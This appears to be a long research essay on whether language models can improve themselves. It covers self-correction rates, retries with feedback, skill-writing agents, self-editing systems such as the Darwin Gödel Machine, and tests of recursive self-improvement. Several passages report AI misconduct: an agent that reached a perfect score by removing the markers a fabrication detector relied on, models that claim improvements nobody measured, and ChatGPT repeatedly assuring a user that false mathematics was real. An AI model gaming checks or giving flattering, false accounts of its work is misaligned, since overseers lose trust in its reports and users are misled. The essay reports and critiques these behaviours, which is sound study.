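Some measures of information reflect this difference. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines the usable information in a text as the amount by which it reduces uncertainty for an observer who can run only certain predictors. Suppose an observer can read but not calculate, and knows that 8,051 is the product of two primes. The smaller one must be below 90, which leaves 24 possibilities, or about 4.6 bits of uncertainty if all seem equally likely. After reading the model's calculation,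 the observer has no uncertainty left. Unlike information in the standard sense, usable information can increase through computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops a related measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

The term "elicitation" is more useful if it covers only what a model could already do with a similar amount of computation. Sharpening is elicitation in this sense, since it makes a model more consistent at choosing among answers it often gives, but working out something that takes 100,000 tokens of new reasoning is not. One could defend the third premise with a broader definition that covers every result of a fixed-weight model, since the weights must have supported it somehow. Under that definition, a pocket calculator that multiplies two numbers for the first time also elicits an answer it already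 had.

### The mathematics of October 2026

Factoring 8,051 is a trivial case. The strongest evidence that models can derive important things nobody knew comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, which puts the share it solved or advanced at about 9%. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

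Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, from the same month, reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as OpenAI's proof did. The model can't have memorized this answer, because the whole field had expected the opposite.

Starting a run with a single prompt limits what people contribute afterwards, but the run may still execute code, call a proof checker or launch many attempts in parallel. The proof code suggests that a checker played some part in OpenAI's results, either during the runs or afterwards. "No human input" doesn't rule out any of these methods for Anthropic's algorithm either. These results show what models can do with very little human help, but they don't establish that text alone was enough.

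This has limited bearing on the argument about information. A proof checker can only show what the text it receives already implies, so it can't add information about the world either. Even if the models had such tools, they produced important new knowledge from information that people already had. An internet search would have brought in outside information, but presumably not the missing proofs.

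### New knowledge and new ability

New knowledge doesn't necessarily make a model better at finding more of it. For example, factoring 8,051 doesn't make the model any better at factoring. The model can still use the factors later in the session, such as to read a message encrypted with 8,051 as a toy key, since that type of encryption relies on the factors being secret.

The model does become better at factoring if it also notes the method of looking for a square slightly above the number. Given 9,991, it can now write 100² − 3² and get 97 × 103 almost immediately. The method works well only when the two factors are close together, so the improvement is narrow, and it lasts only while the note is in the context. To become better at improving, the model would need to write something that helps it discover such methods, for example a good procedure for deciding which special cases to examine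 first.

The results of October 2026 are mainly new knowledge. In a new session, the model can use the 3-SAT algorithm at once if it is in the context, but would otherwise have to find it again. Having the algorithm doesn't by itself make the model better at mathematical research. To test whether its earlier work improves its research ability, one could give the model a fresh set of open problems with and without that work in the context, and compare how many it solves with the same amount of computing. An improvement on problems unrelated to the earlier work would be evidence of a new ability.

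### Limits of principle and limits of degree

Even with an endless context and no mistakes, a model in a text-only session couldn't learn facts about the world that nobody gave it and that don't follow from what it has. For example, it may reason that a supplier has probably raised its prices, but it can't find out whether that happened.

The model also can't change how its weights respond to text. It can write better instructions, but the same weights have to interpret them. How much this limits the model depends on the weights. The transformer that Qiu and colleagues constructed can compute any computable function if it is given the right instructions, but no instructions can make the coin predictor do a task that a student could describe in a sentence. Large language models are somewhere in between, and probably much closer to the constructed transformer when the task is easy to explain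 in words.

The other limits are matters of degree, but some are so severe that they are practically absolute. The outcome of a machine-learning experiment follows from the code, the data and the random numbers used, so a model that had all of these could in principle work it out in writing. But a large training run may take 10²⁵ operations. A model with a trillion weights performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ operations while it writes a million tokens, enough to complete about one part in five million of the simulation even if it could use them all for that purpose. The amount of computation required is therefore a serious obstacle to improving AI systems by thought alone, even for a model that has all the necessary information.

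The length and reliability of a model's calculations are easier to change. A longer context allows a longer calculation, and a lower error rate makes more of that length usable. Developers can lower the error rate through training. Within a text-only session, the model can lower it mainly by rereading its work and correcting mistakes.

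## Revising answers without outside feedback

Rereading its answers helps a model only if it corrects more wrong answers than it introduces. In a text-only session, nothing outside the model checks its answers, so it may be unable to tell whether a revision made an answer better or worse.

### Draft, critique and revision

In the usual procedure, the model writes a draft, writes a critique of it, and then writes a new version with both in its context. It repeats this until it finds nothing left to fix or reaches a set number of rounds. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Self-Refine* with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. In one of their examples, a program adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. The model points out in its critique that this is slow and that n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total, then revises the program to use the formula.

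When models revised their own answers, their scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven kinds of task. GPT-4's revised chat replies beat its first drafts in 74.6% of comparisons. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, revision raised its score from 15% to 45%, probably because a missing concept is easy to notice. In mathematics, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's critique of its own mathematics was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. The gains shrank with each round of revision. On the sentence task, the average score for the three models rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round, 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three.

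Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that revision made models' reasoning worse. They had each model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 grade-school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often seem relevant to the question, so asking the model to review its answer may have pushed it towards them.

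Huang and colleagues found that earlier studies reporting large gains on the same tests had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the revision as soon as they matched. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions under this rule, but random guessing would also score well on a multiple-choice test if each question ended at the first correct guess.

### A model with two rates

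*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separates a model's ability to keep right answers from its ability to repair wrong ones. Let b be the probability that a revision breaks a right answer and c the probability that it repairs a wrong one. If a is the accuracy before a round of revision, the accuracy afterwards is

a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

Suppose b = 0.05 and c = 0.15. A model that starts at 60% keeps 57 points of that and gains 6 from repairs, so it rises to 63%. A model that starts at 80% keeps 76 points and gains 3, so it falls to 79%. If the rates stay constant, both move towards the same limit,

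c / (b + c) = 0.15 / 0.20 = 75%

and each round closes a fifth of the remaining distance.

A high starting accuracy makes revision risky. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that for revision to help a model with 75% accuracy, the share of wrong answers it repairs must be more than 3 times the share of right answers it breaks. At 95% accuracy, it must be more than 19 times that share. Accuracy would then fall if revision broke more than one in 19 right answers, even if it repaired every wrong one.

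In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the constant-rate assumption with eight models. They estimated the rates from one round, and the resulting curves closely matched accuracy over five rounds. However, the model received only its latest answer in each round, not the whole history, which makes constant rates more likely.

The rates can also change because the model fixes the easy mistakes first. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are slips, which it repairs 30% of the time, and the other half are misunderstandings, which it never repairs. At first c is 0.15. After one round, slips make up a smaller share of the wrong answers, so c falls to about 0.12. Even if revision never made a right answer wrong, a model that started at 60% could not get past 80%, although the formula with a constant c gives 100%.

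For improvement to continue, the model would have to get better at revising. It might write itself a rule such as "put the answer back into the original equation before changing it". If this lowered b, the chance of replacing a right answer with a wrong one, to 0.02 and raised c, the chance of correcting a wrong answer, to 0.20, the limit on accuracy would rise to about 91%. The model would need more rules of this kind to improve beyond that. Alternatively, an outside check could prevent it from replacing right answers. With b = 0 and c still at 0.15, a model that started at 60% would reach about 92% after ten rounds and keep approaching 100%.

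### What newer models do

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured both rates for 29 models with downloadable weights, including some trained to reason at length. The last column of the table below is calculated from these rates, assuming they stay constant.

| Model and test | Right answers broken (b) | Wrong answers repaired (c) | Accuracy before and after one revision | Limit, c/(b + c) |
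|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, grade-school mathematics | 19.1% | 35.0% | 17.4% → 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, grade-school mathematics | 4.2% | 48.1% | 79.5% → 86.1% | 92% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, grade-school mathematics | 2.5% | 27.3% | 92.5% → 92.2% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 5.4% | 35.0% | 89.3% → 88.2% | 87% |

The second and third models, both reasoning models, changed few right answers to wrong ones, but Phi-4-reasoning-plus had such high initial accuracy that even these few errors offset its corrections. Its result needs some caution because about half of its first attempts hit a 1,024-token limit before the reasoning was finished. Across all models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 in mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

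A reasoning model often corrects itself before it answers, so asking it to revise afterward can fix only the mistakes that remain, and these may be harder. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model corrected only 20% of its errors and gained little after the first round, while GPT-3.5 reached 68% after three rounds. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help with the other errors. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that incorrect reasoning contains more unproductive reflection than correct reasoning of the same length.

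Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared revising an answer with answering again. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, revision was no better than a fresh attempt for four of five models, and slightly worse for the fifth. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among the five, went from 94.8% to 95.3%. Revision made all five models less accurate at guessing the rating that went with a film review. Two newer GPT-5 models showed the same pattern. Human non-experts did improve under the same conditions, from 83.0% to 88.0% on the mathematics questions.

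Tao and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the answer without outside information. That claim is too strong, because further calculation can reveal what the question already implies, as the factoring of 8,051 showed. Their measurements are better evidence than their explanation, but the measurements cover only a few kinds of task.

Revision works much better when a model can easily check its answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logical formulas and asked for true-or-false values that would satisfy them. Finding such values is hard, but checking them is easy because a model can substitute them into the formula. One revision raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0%, DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. Four of the five models,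 including Gemini 3 Pro, turned a right answer into a wrong one on less than 0.5% of the formulas, and the fifth did so on 2.1%.

In the same study, some gains on harder expert questions look less like the result of correcting errors. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, but it changed 63% of its correct answers to wrong ones. A model that kept every answer it could confirm would not lose so many, so it seems mostly to have answered again and got more right by chance.

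Recent models still differ a lot in how much they gain from reviewing their answers. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can identify when to trust a research recommendation despite errors in the simulation behind it. A review turn corrected 31 of GPT-5.6 Sol's choices and introduced 10 new errors. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of two.

Developers can train models to revise better. Chen and colleagues describe ThinkTwice, which rewards a model both for solving problems and for refining its solutions. This training can lower b or raise c, but it changes the model's weights, which a text-only session cannot do.

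### Gains that only look like correction

A second answer may be better than the first for reasons other than finding a mistake, the simplest being a bad first prompt. In one Self-Refine experiment, the published score on a sentence-writing task rose from 44.0% to 67.0% with revision. Huang and colleagues suspected that the feedback prompt explained the task better than the original prompt did. When they put the full instructions into the original prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

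A revision may also just repair the format. If 5 of 100 answers are correct but lack the label the grading software requires, a second pass that adds the label raises the score by 5 points without changing any reasoning. Format repair may explain part of Llama 3.1 8B's jump from 17.4% to 43.0%, since 17.4% is suspiciously low for grade-school mathematics.

Extra attempts can also raise accuracy, even when no attempt corrects another. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If it makes nine independent attempts and the majority decides, the answer is right about 73% of the time. (If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time.) A fair test of revision therefore has to compare it with alternatives that use as much computation. Huang and colleagues did this for a method in which copies of a model debate one another. With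 nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on grade-school mathematics, while a plain majority vote scored 88.2%.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 34 configurations of such methods. On 1,000 questions from many subjects, Llama 3.1 70B scored 64.3% with a single step-by-step answer. The best configuration scored 71.4% using about 20 times the computation. In this configuration, five copies of the model answered independently, and further copies read and combined the answers over several stages. Majority voting reached 68.7% and debate 70.0%. Self-refinement scored below 64.3% in every configuration, although it used more computation than the single answer.

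The best method beat voting by 2.7 points, so reading and combining several attempts may work better than counting their answers. But the method needs independent copies, which a text-only session can't supply.

Revision can also improve an answer's fluency more than its accuracy. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine models revise their own translations of literary texts. Professional translators then compared DeepSeek-V3's first and revised versions without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the revised version for fluency in 97.5% of cases and for accuracy in 76.1%. The preference on accuracy came almost entirely from Spanish. In German, the translators preferred the revised version for accuracy in 14 cases and the first version in 13.

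In a larger evaluation, translators scored the complete texts. General revision raised GPT-5.2's overall score by 5.6 points on a 100-point scale and its score for style and terminology by 6.5, but lowered its accuracy score by 1.2. The edits didn't concentrate on words the model had been unsure of, which is where one would expect them if it were looking for mistakes. Tan and colleagues conclude that revision moves a text towards what the revising model would naturally write. When a much weaker model revised DeepSeek-V3's translations, an automatic quality score fell from 85.7 to 75.9 in one round.

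### When models talk to each other

Two models in conversation influence each other in a similar way. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems with a Mistral model's solution to each in its context. Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its wrong answers but abandoned 114 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, the Mistral model corrected 263 answers, broke 10, and rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Conversation can therefore improve a weaker model's answers but worsen a stronger one's. Extending the conversation doesn't solve this, since Wunderlich and colleagues got the best results from debate with only two rounds, and with two agents, extra rounds made the answers worse.

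If nobody sets a task, a conversation between two copies of a model can lose its subject. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report from May 2025, describes open-ended conversations of this kind. In 90 to 100% of them, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their existence. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity, and many included Sanskrit, strings of emoji or almost empty messages. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

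A small bias can cause this drift because each message becomes input for the next. Suppose a conversation on any other subject has a 10% chance per turn of moving to a favourite theme, and a conversation on that theme has a 1% chance per turn of leaving it. In the long run, the share of conversations on the theme will be 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. If they all start on other subjects, the share reaches 88% after 30 turns. A user who keeps asking for a definite result can interrupt the drift, but two copies of one model have the same bias and tend to reinforce it.

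As this happens, the messages may seem to get deeper, and each copy may praise the other's last message. These changes are drift in style and subject, and they aren't evidence that either copy has become better at anything.

### Chats in which a model reports that it has improved

Suppose a user types "recursively improve yourself", and the model replies that it has completed five upgrade cycles and now reasons 40% better. In a text-only session, its weights have not changed, and nobody has measured its reasoning. The model produced the figure because a claim of success is a likely continuation of such a request. Training on human ratings may make such claims more likely, since people often prefer agreeable answers.

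A model is badly placed to judge its own revisions. Models tend to rate their own work too highly, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection", which falls well short of the access to its own workings that a model would need to report on them accurately. Asking the model whether it is sure doesn't help much, because its earlier claim is now in the context and makes it more likely to give an answer that agrees.

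The report may still be partly true. If the model wrote down a useful method, its later answers in that session may be better. But a user can easily overestimate the improvement, because a model that has described itself as more advanced may also start writing in a more confident and elaborate style.

In August 2025, *The New York Times* described a Canadian corporate recruiter who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and became convinced that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. He asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He began to break free of the belief when he described the discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that it was extremely unlikely to be true. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a July 2025 essay on LessWrong, addresses people who believed that long conversations had awakened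 a new personality in the model, or that they and the model had made a scientific breakthrough together. Such accounts show that a model's repeated assurances can convince an intelligent person of something false, though they can't show how common these beliefs are.

Gemini's answer was useful largely because the earlier conversation was not in its context. A proper test of a claimed improvement uses the same idea:

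1. Before looking at any results, choose about 200 new tasks with known answers or clear grading rules. None of them should have come up in the chat.
2. Give each task to the supposedly improved model, with the whole chat in its context, and to an untouched copy of the same model in a new session. Use the same settings and the same limit on output, and switch off any memory that carries over between sessions. Start every task from a fresh copy of the chat, so that the tasks can't influence each other.
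3. Add a third group that receives only a plain instruction such as "work carefully and check your answer". If it does just as well, the upgrade cycles added nothing.
4. Remove any mention of upgrades or versions from the answers, shuffle them, and have people or software grade them without knowing which group they came from.

Suppose the two main versions differ on 30 of the 200 tasks, with the supposedly improved one right on 18 of these and the untouched copy right on 12. The difference is 3 percentage points, but 30 coin flips would split at least this unevenly about 36% of the time. A split of 24 to 6 would be good evidence that the chat had helped, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 700 tests.

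Even that would show only better performance for the rest of the session. To test whether the model had become better at improving, one could have the earlier version and the supposedly improved one each write instructions for a kind of task that neither has seen, then give each set to fresh copies of the model. If the copies consistently did better across several kinds of task with the supposedly improved version's instructions, the claim of recursive self-improvement would have some support. The model would then have to repeat the process and show that its next set of instructions was better again.

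## Sessions with tests, notes and editable software

With a checker, software can compare a revised answer with the previous one and keep the better one, which makes revision much less risky. The checker can also return a message about what went wrong. In several controlled studies from 2026, however, these messages helped models no more than simply trying again.

### Repair guided by a proof checker

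Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. When Lean rejects a step, it returns an error message. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to prove that n + 0 = n. The model tries the rule that the order of addition doesn't matter, and Lean rejects the step. A second model, trained on repairs, then receives the state of the proof, the failed step and the error message. It proposes the rule that adding zero changes nothing, which completes the proof.

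The test covered 1,990 theorems. With five candidate steps at each point, the search proved 29.9% of them. One repair per failed step raised this to 33.5%, and three repairs raised it only to 34.0%.

The first repair also increased the average time per theorem from 116 to 192 seconds. Trying eight candidates without any repair took 201 seconds and proved 34.8% of theorems, slightly more than repair did in about the same time. Repair had its clearest advantage when the search tried only one candidate at each point. It then raised the share of theorems proved from 7.1% to 9.0% and added less than a second per theorem.

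### Feedback or another attempt

A model that tries again may succeed by luck. To separate luck from the value of feedback, several researchers have used placebo controls, as in medical trials. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small programming models up to eight retries on each of 378 tasks. For some retries, the model was given only the task. For others, it was also given the failed program, with either the test results or only a notice that the program was wrong.

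The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first attempt and 68.8% after retries, whether it received test results or only the bare notice. It solved 74.9% when it started again instead, so the 12-point gain after retries with test results doesn't show that the feedback helped.

Verma attributes this to anchoring. When the context contained a failed program, the models wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started from scratch. Anchoring did less harm to models whose first attempts were better. For the largest model tested, with 7 billion weights, all the methods did about equally well, so the harm may be small for today's best models.

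Starting again still depends on the checker to recognize a success. If a model gets 20% of its attempts right, eight independent attempts have an 83% chance of including at least one right one, which a checker can pick out. Without a checker, an attempt picked at random is right only 20% of the time.

Test results can help a model that has its failed program in its context. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) collected 290 cases in which all eight attempts by a small model had failed. Further attempts with only a failed program in the context solved 8 of these. Adding generic advice raised the number to 11, and adding facts from the failed tests raised it to 26, the same number solved by starting again.

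Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, found much the same in Lean with a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, but not with the specialized DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. Each model had four attempts per problem in each condition:

| What the prompt added to the problem | Solved by Qwen, of 167 | Solved by DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Only an instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
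| The model's failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The failed proof and another problem's error message | 26 | 16 |
| The error message alone | 41 | 30 |
| Another problem's error message alone | 39 | 32 |

For Qwen, the right error message undid most of the harm from the failed proof, mainly when that proof used outdated Lean syntax, which the message exposed. Without the failed proof, the right message was no clear improvement over a wrong one. Over 64 attempts on a separate set of 11 problems, Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs with repair and 62.8% with fresh attempts, but with so few problems, that difference could be chance. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% of runs with repair and 75.3% with fresh attempts, a difference too large to be chance.

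Feedback can also help even when it doesn't address the latest failure. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026), a model wrote programs for a simulated robot arm that lifts and stacks cubes. Five plain retries fixed 68.3% of 252 failed first attempts. Retries fixed 85.3% when software identified the type of failure and added a matching instruction, such as to lift the object after grasping it. They fixed 86.1% with instructions chosen for a different failure on the same task, and the same share with one fixed set of instructions per task. The model apparently needed general advice about the task more than a diagnosis of each failure.

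These studies used fairly small models. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on 200 real software bugs. Letting the agents run code raised the share of bugs they fixed by only 1.25 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason is that the agents chose their own tests, and between 81% and 100% of their failed fixes had passed those tests before failing the official ones. The models may also have seen some of these public bugs in training, although an agent with an older open model did not benefit from running code either.

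A good checker is still very useful to a strong model. In *Par for the Proof* (2026), a frontier model repeatedly proposed shorter versions of Lean proofs, and the software kept each one that compiled and scored better. The proofs became 80.5% shorter on average, at $2.83 per problem. The results depended on how many checked attempts the budget could buy, and giving the model more information or structure made little difference.

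### Notes that carry lessons forward

A model can receive general advice before it fails at a task. When Aphale and Singh gave the robot's model the fixed instructions from the start, along with a slightly different prompt, its first-attempt success rate rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. An agent can also write such advice itself after one task and use it in the next.

Qizheng Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a method for doing this. The notes form a "playbook", and one model plays three roles:

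1. The generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context.
2. The reflector reads the attempt and any feedback, such as an error message, and works out what helped and what went wrong.
3. The curator turns these lessons into short new entries.

Ordinary software then adds the entries without rewording the old ones. It also counts how often each entry has helped or done harm, and merges near-duplicates.

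This division of labour prevents the model from losing useful details when it updates its notes. In an earlier approach, the model rewrote all its notes after every task. In one run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens after 60 steps, and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved without notes. Losses can also be gradual. If each rewrite kept 95% of the details, about 36% would remain after 20 rewrites.

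On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps such as email and payments, the playbook raised the average score of an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.4%. Without access to correct answers, the agent still reached 57.2%, because running its code showed whether the code worked. But on financial questions without reliable feedback, the notes sometimes made answers worse. The instructions for the three roles never change, so the method doesn't make the agent better at taking notes.

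### Skills written by people and by models

A skill is a more organized kind of note, a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the harness loads for tasks that need it. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents on 86 tasks from 11 fields. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills the models wrote for themselves gave no measurable gain.

The models had to write their skills before attempting the task, so they could include only what they already knew, while a human expert could add something new. A fairer test of self-improvement would let a model write skills after attempting similar tasks and receiving feedback.

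Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Recursa*, report such a test from November 2026. Recursa works on legal research questions about a fictional law firm with 9,288 files. It first reads the files, sets itself practice tasks and writes skills from both. It then works through 150 training tasks with feedback. Agents called learners divide up the tasks, and each learner repeats four steps:

1. Have copies of the model attempt the tasks.
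2. Diagnose the failures.
3. Edit the skills and instructions.
4. Retry the affected tasks and a sample of tasks that had already passed, and keep an edit only if it fixes failures without causing new ones.

A parent learner merges the results and records what did and didn't work, to guide later learning.

The table shows the share of 100 separate test tasks on which an answer met every requirement.

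| Stage | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No learned skills | 30% | 35% |
| Skills from reading and self-set practice | 33% | 34% |
| Skills after feedback on training tasks | 55% | 46% |

The middle row agrees with SkillsBench. Skills from reading and self-set practice hardly changed accuracy, although they cut the DeepSeek model's steps and input by a fifth to a quarter. Skills written after feedback helped a lot. For example, one question asked for the latest signed acquisition with a "no-shop" clause, which bars the seller from looking for other buyers. Without these skills, the Qwen model accepted only clauses with that heading. With them, it also searched for "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation" and found a later deal.

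The 55% is probably a little too high. It comes from the second of five rounds. The skills from the first round scored higher on the training tasks, 51.3% against 48.7%, but only 48.0% on the test tasks. Someone who chose between these two rounds by training score would have got 48.0%.

Recursa could become better at improving itself, because the same model solves the tasks and edits the skills, and its notes on learning carry over between rounds. But Zhu and colleagues report no comparison between its early and late learners, so the gains show only that its legal research improved. The model's weights and the rest of the harness stayed fixed.

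### Agents that edit their own code

In 2023, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), an early example of an improver that works on itself. The improver is a short program that takes another program and a scoring function, prompts a language model for several better versions of that program, and returns the one with the highest score.

They then gave the improver its own code to improve. The software scored each new improver by having it improve programs for sample tasks and averaging the results. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used methods such as genetic algorithms, which combine parts of good candidates. The improved version beat the original even on five tasks that weren't used to develop it. With GPT-3.5, the improver got worse on average. Whether the improver got better or worse depended on the model's weights, which never changed.

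The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, applies the idea to a complete coding agent. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires proof that a rewrite is worthwhile, but this one relies on tests:

1. An archive starts with a single agent, made of a language model and a simple harness.
2. The software picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
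3. A model reads records of the parent's failures and proposes a change. The parent then makes this change in a copy of its own code.
4. The software tests the new agent on coding tasks.
5. If the new agent still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The last rule matters because a change that lowers the score at first may make a later improvement possible. If the search kept only the best agent, it would lose such changes.

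After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful changes included better editing tools and a step that generates several solutions and picks the best. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The model's weights, the rule for picking parents and the tests stayed fixed. In a separate experiment meant to stop agents from inventing tool results, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

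The improved harness, which originally used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also worked with other models. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. This shows that better tools and procedures can transfer between models, but it doesn't show that the ability to invent them also transfers.

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing its own code. As a partial test, they ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits. This version reached about 39%, compared with 50% for the full system. Allowing the editor to change seems to have helped, though luck is hard to rule out because the runs are so expensive to repeat.

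### Successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent that solves many tasks may still produce weak descendants. Suppose agent A scores 50% and its descendants average 45%, while agent B scores 40% and its descendants average 55%. A search based only on current scores would favour A. The Huxley Gödel Machine (2025) estimates each agent's potential from its descendants' results, and would favour B. Liu and colleagues point out that such estimates depend on how the search produced the descendants. The Huxley Gödel Machine is better at finding agents with strong descendants, but it doesn't revise its own search rule, which people wrote.

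The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. If an evaluator becomes stricter, an agent's score may fall even though the agent has improved. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang explain that the system divides its run into epochs to keep the scores stable. According to Liu and colleagues, it also uses tasks with known answers to control when a new evaluator may replace an old one. With equal budgets, evolving evaluators led to better results than fixed ones. This leaves open whether a late version of the whole system is better at improving agents than an early one.

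In *Hyperagents* (2026), the system can edit its own instructions for improving agents, which are part of its code. The paper also measures directly how well an improver works. The improver starts from a given agent and produces a fixed number of candidates. The software picks the candidate that scores best on validation tasks, then measures its gain over the starting agent on test tasks. If the starting agent scores 30% on the test tasks and the chosen candidate scores 38%, the improver's score is 8 percentage points.

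*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent that does machine-learning research. In eight days without human help, the system accepted seven successive rewrites, each of which had to improve results on data that the inner agent never saw. The run improved the inner agent but left the outer agent unchanged.

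### Testing whether the improver improved

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) use the term "swap test" for a comparison in which an earlier and a later improver work on identical copies of one starting agent with equal budgets. If the system's weights are fixed, both improvers should also run on the same weights, each with its own instructions, notes and code. The two resulting agents must then be tested on new tasks that were not used to choose the edits, and the whole procedure must be repeated several times.

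The repetitions matter because chance can produce a small difference. If each improver has three runs, and the gains typically vary by 2 points between runs, the average gains of two equally good improvers would differ by at least 1.6 points about a third of the time.

Few researchers have run such a test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed a better improver, and 23 of those reported some relevant comparison, almost always favourable. Only four compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with equal budgets. Three of the four found the later improver better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng classify the result of the fourth, STOP, as mixed.

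They don't count the transfer experiment in *Hyperagents*, because it transferred the agent that does the tasks along with the agent that makes improvements. Good results on a new task could therefore come from a better improver or just from a better starting agent.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result. Its system improves a model's training data, harness and weights in rounds called terms, and can also revise the instructions that guide these improvements. From the same starting system, the original improver added 4.9 points in the next term and the revised improver added 7.2. After five terms, the total gains were 20.7 and 26.2 points. The revised improver was apparently better, but Liu and colleagues note that the gains per term still shrank in both cases, and that the comparison doesn't include the resources used to revise the improver.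 The top-level agent, which revises the scheduling of improvements, stays fixed, so the recursion stops there.

A similar experiment with AIDE² put one of the research agents that the system had discovered in the role of the outer improver and compared it with the original. Over three runs of 50 steps each, the two finished at about 0.780 and 0.782. The system had become better at research, but not measurably better at improving research agents.

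*Improve How You Improve* (2026) reports some evidence from a simulated robot that searches buildings for objects. With a fixed improver, the robot succeeded in 57.7% of searches. When the improver could revise itself, but started afresh for each type of object, success rose to 60.9%. The paper also compares saved versions of the improver by giving each the same starting programs, which is the right way to test whether the improver itself gets better.

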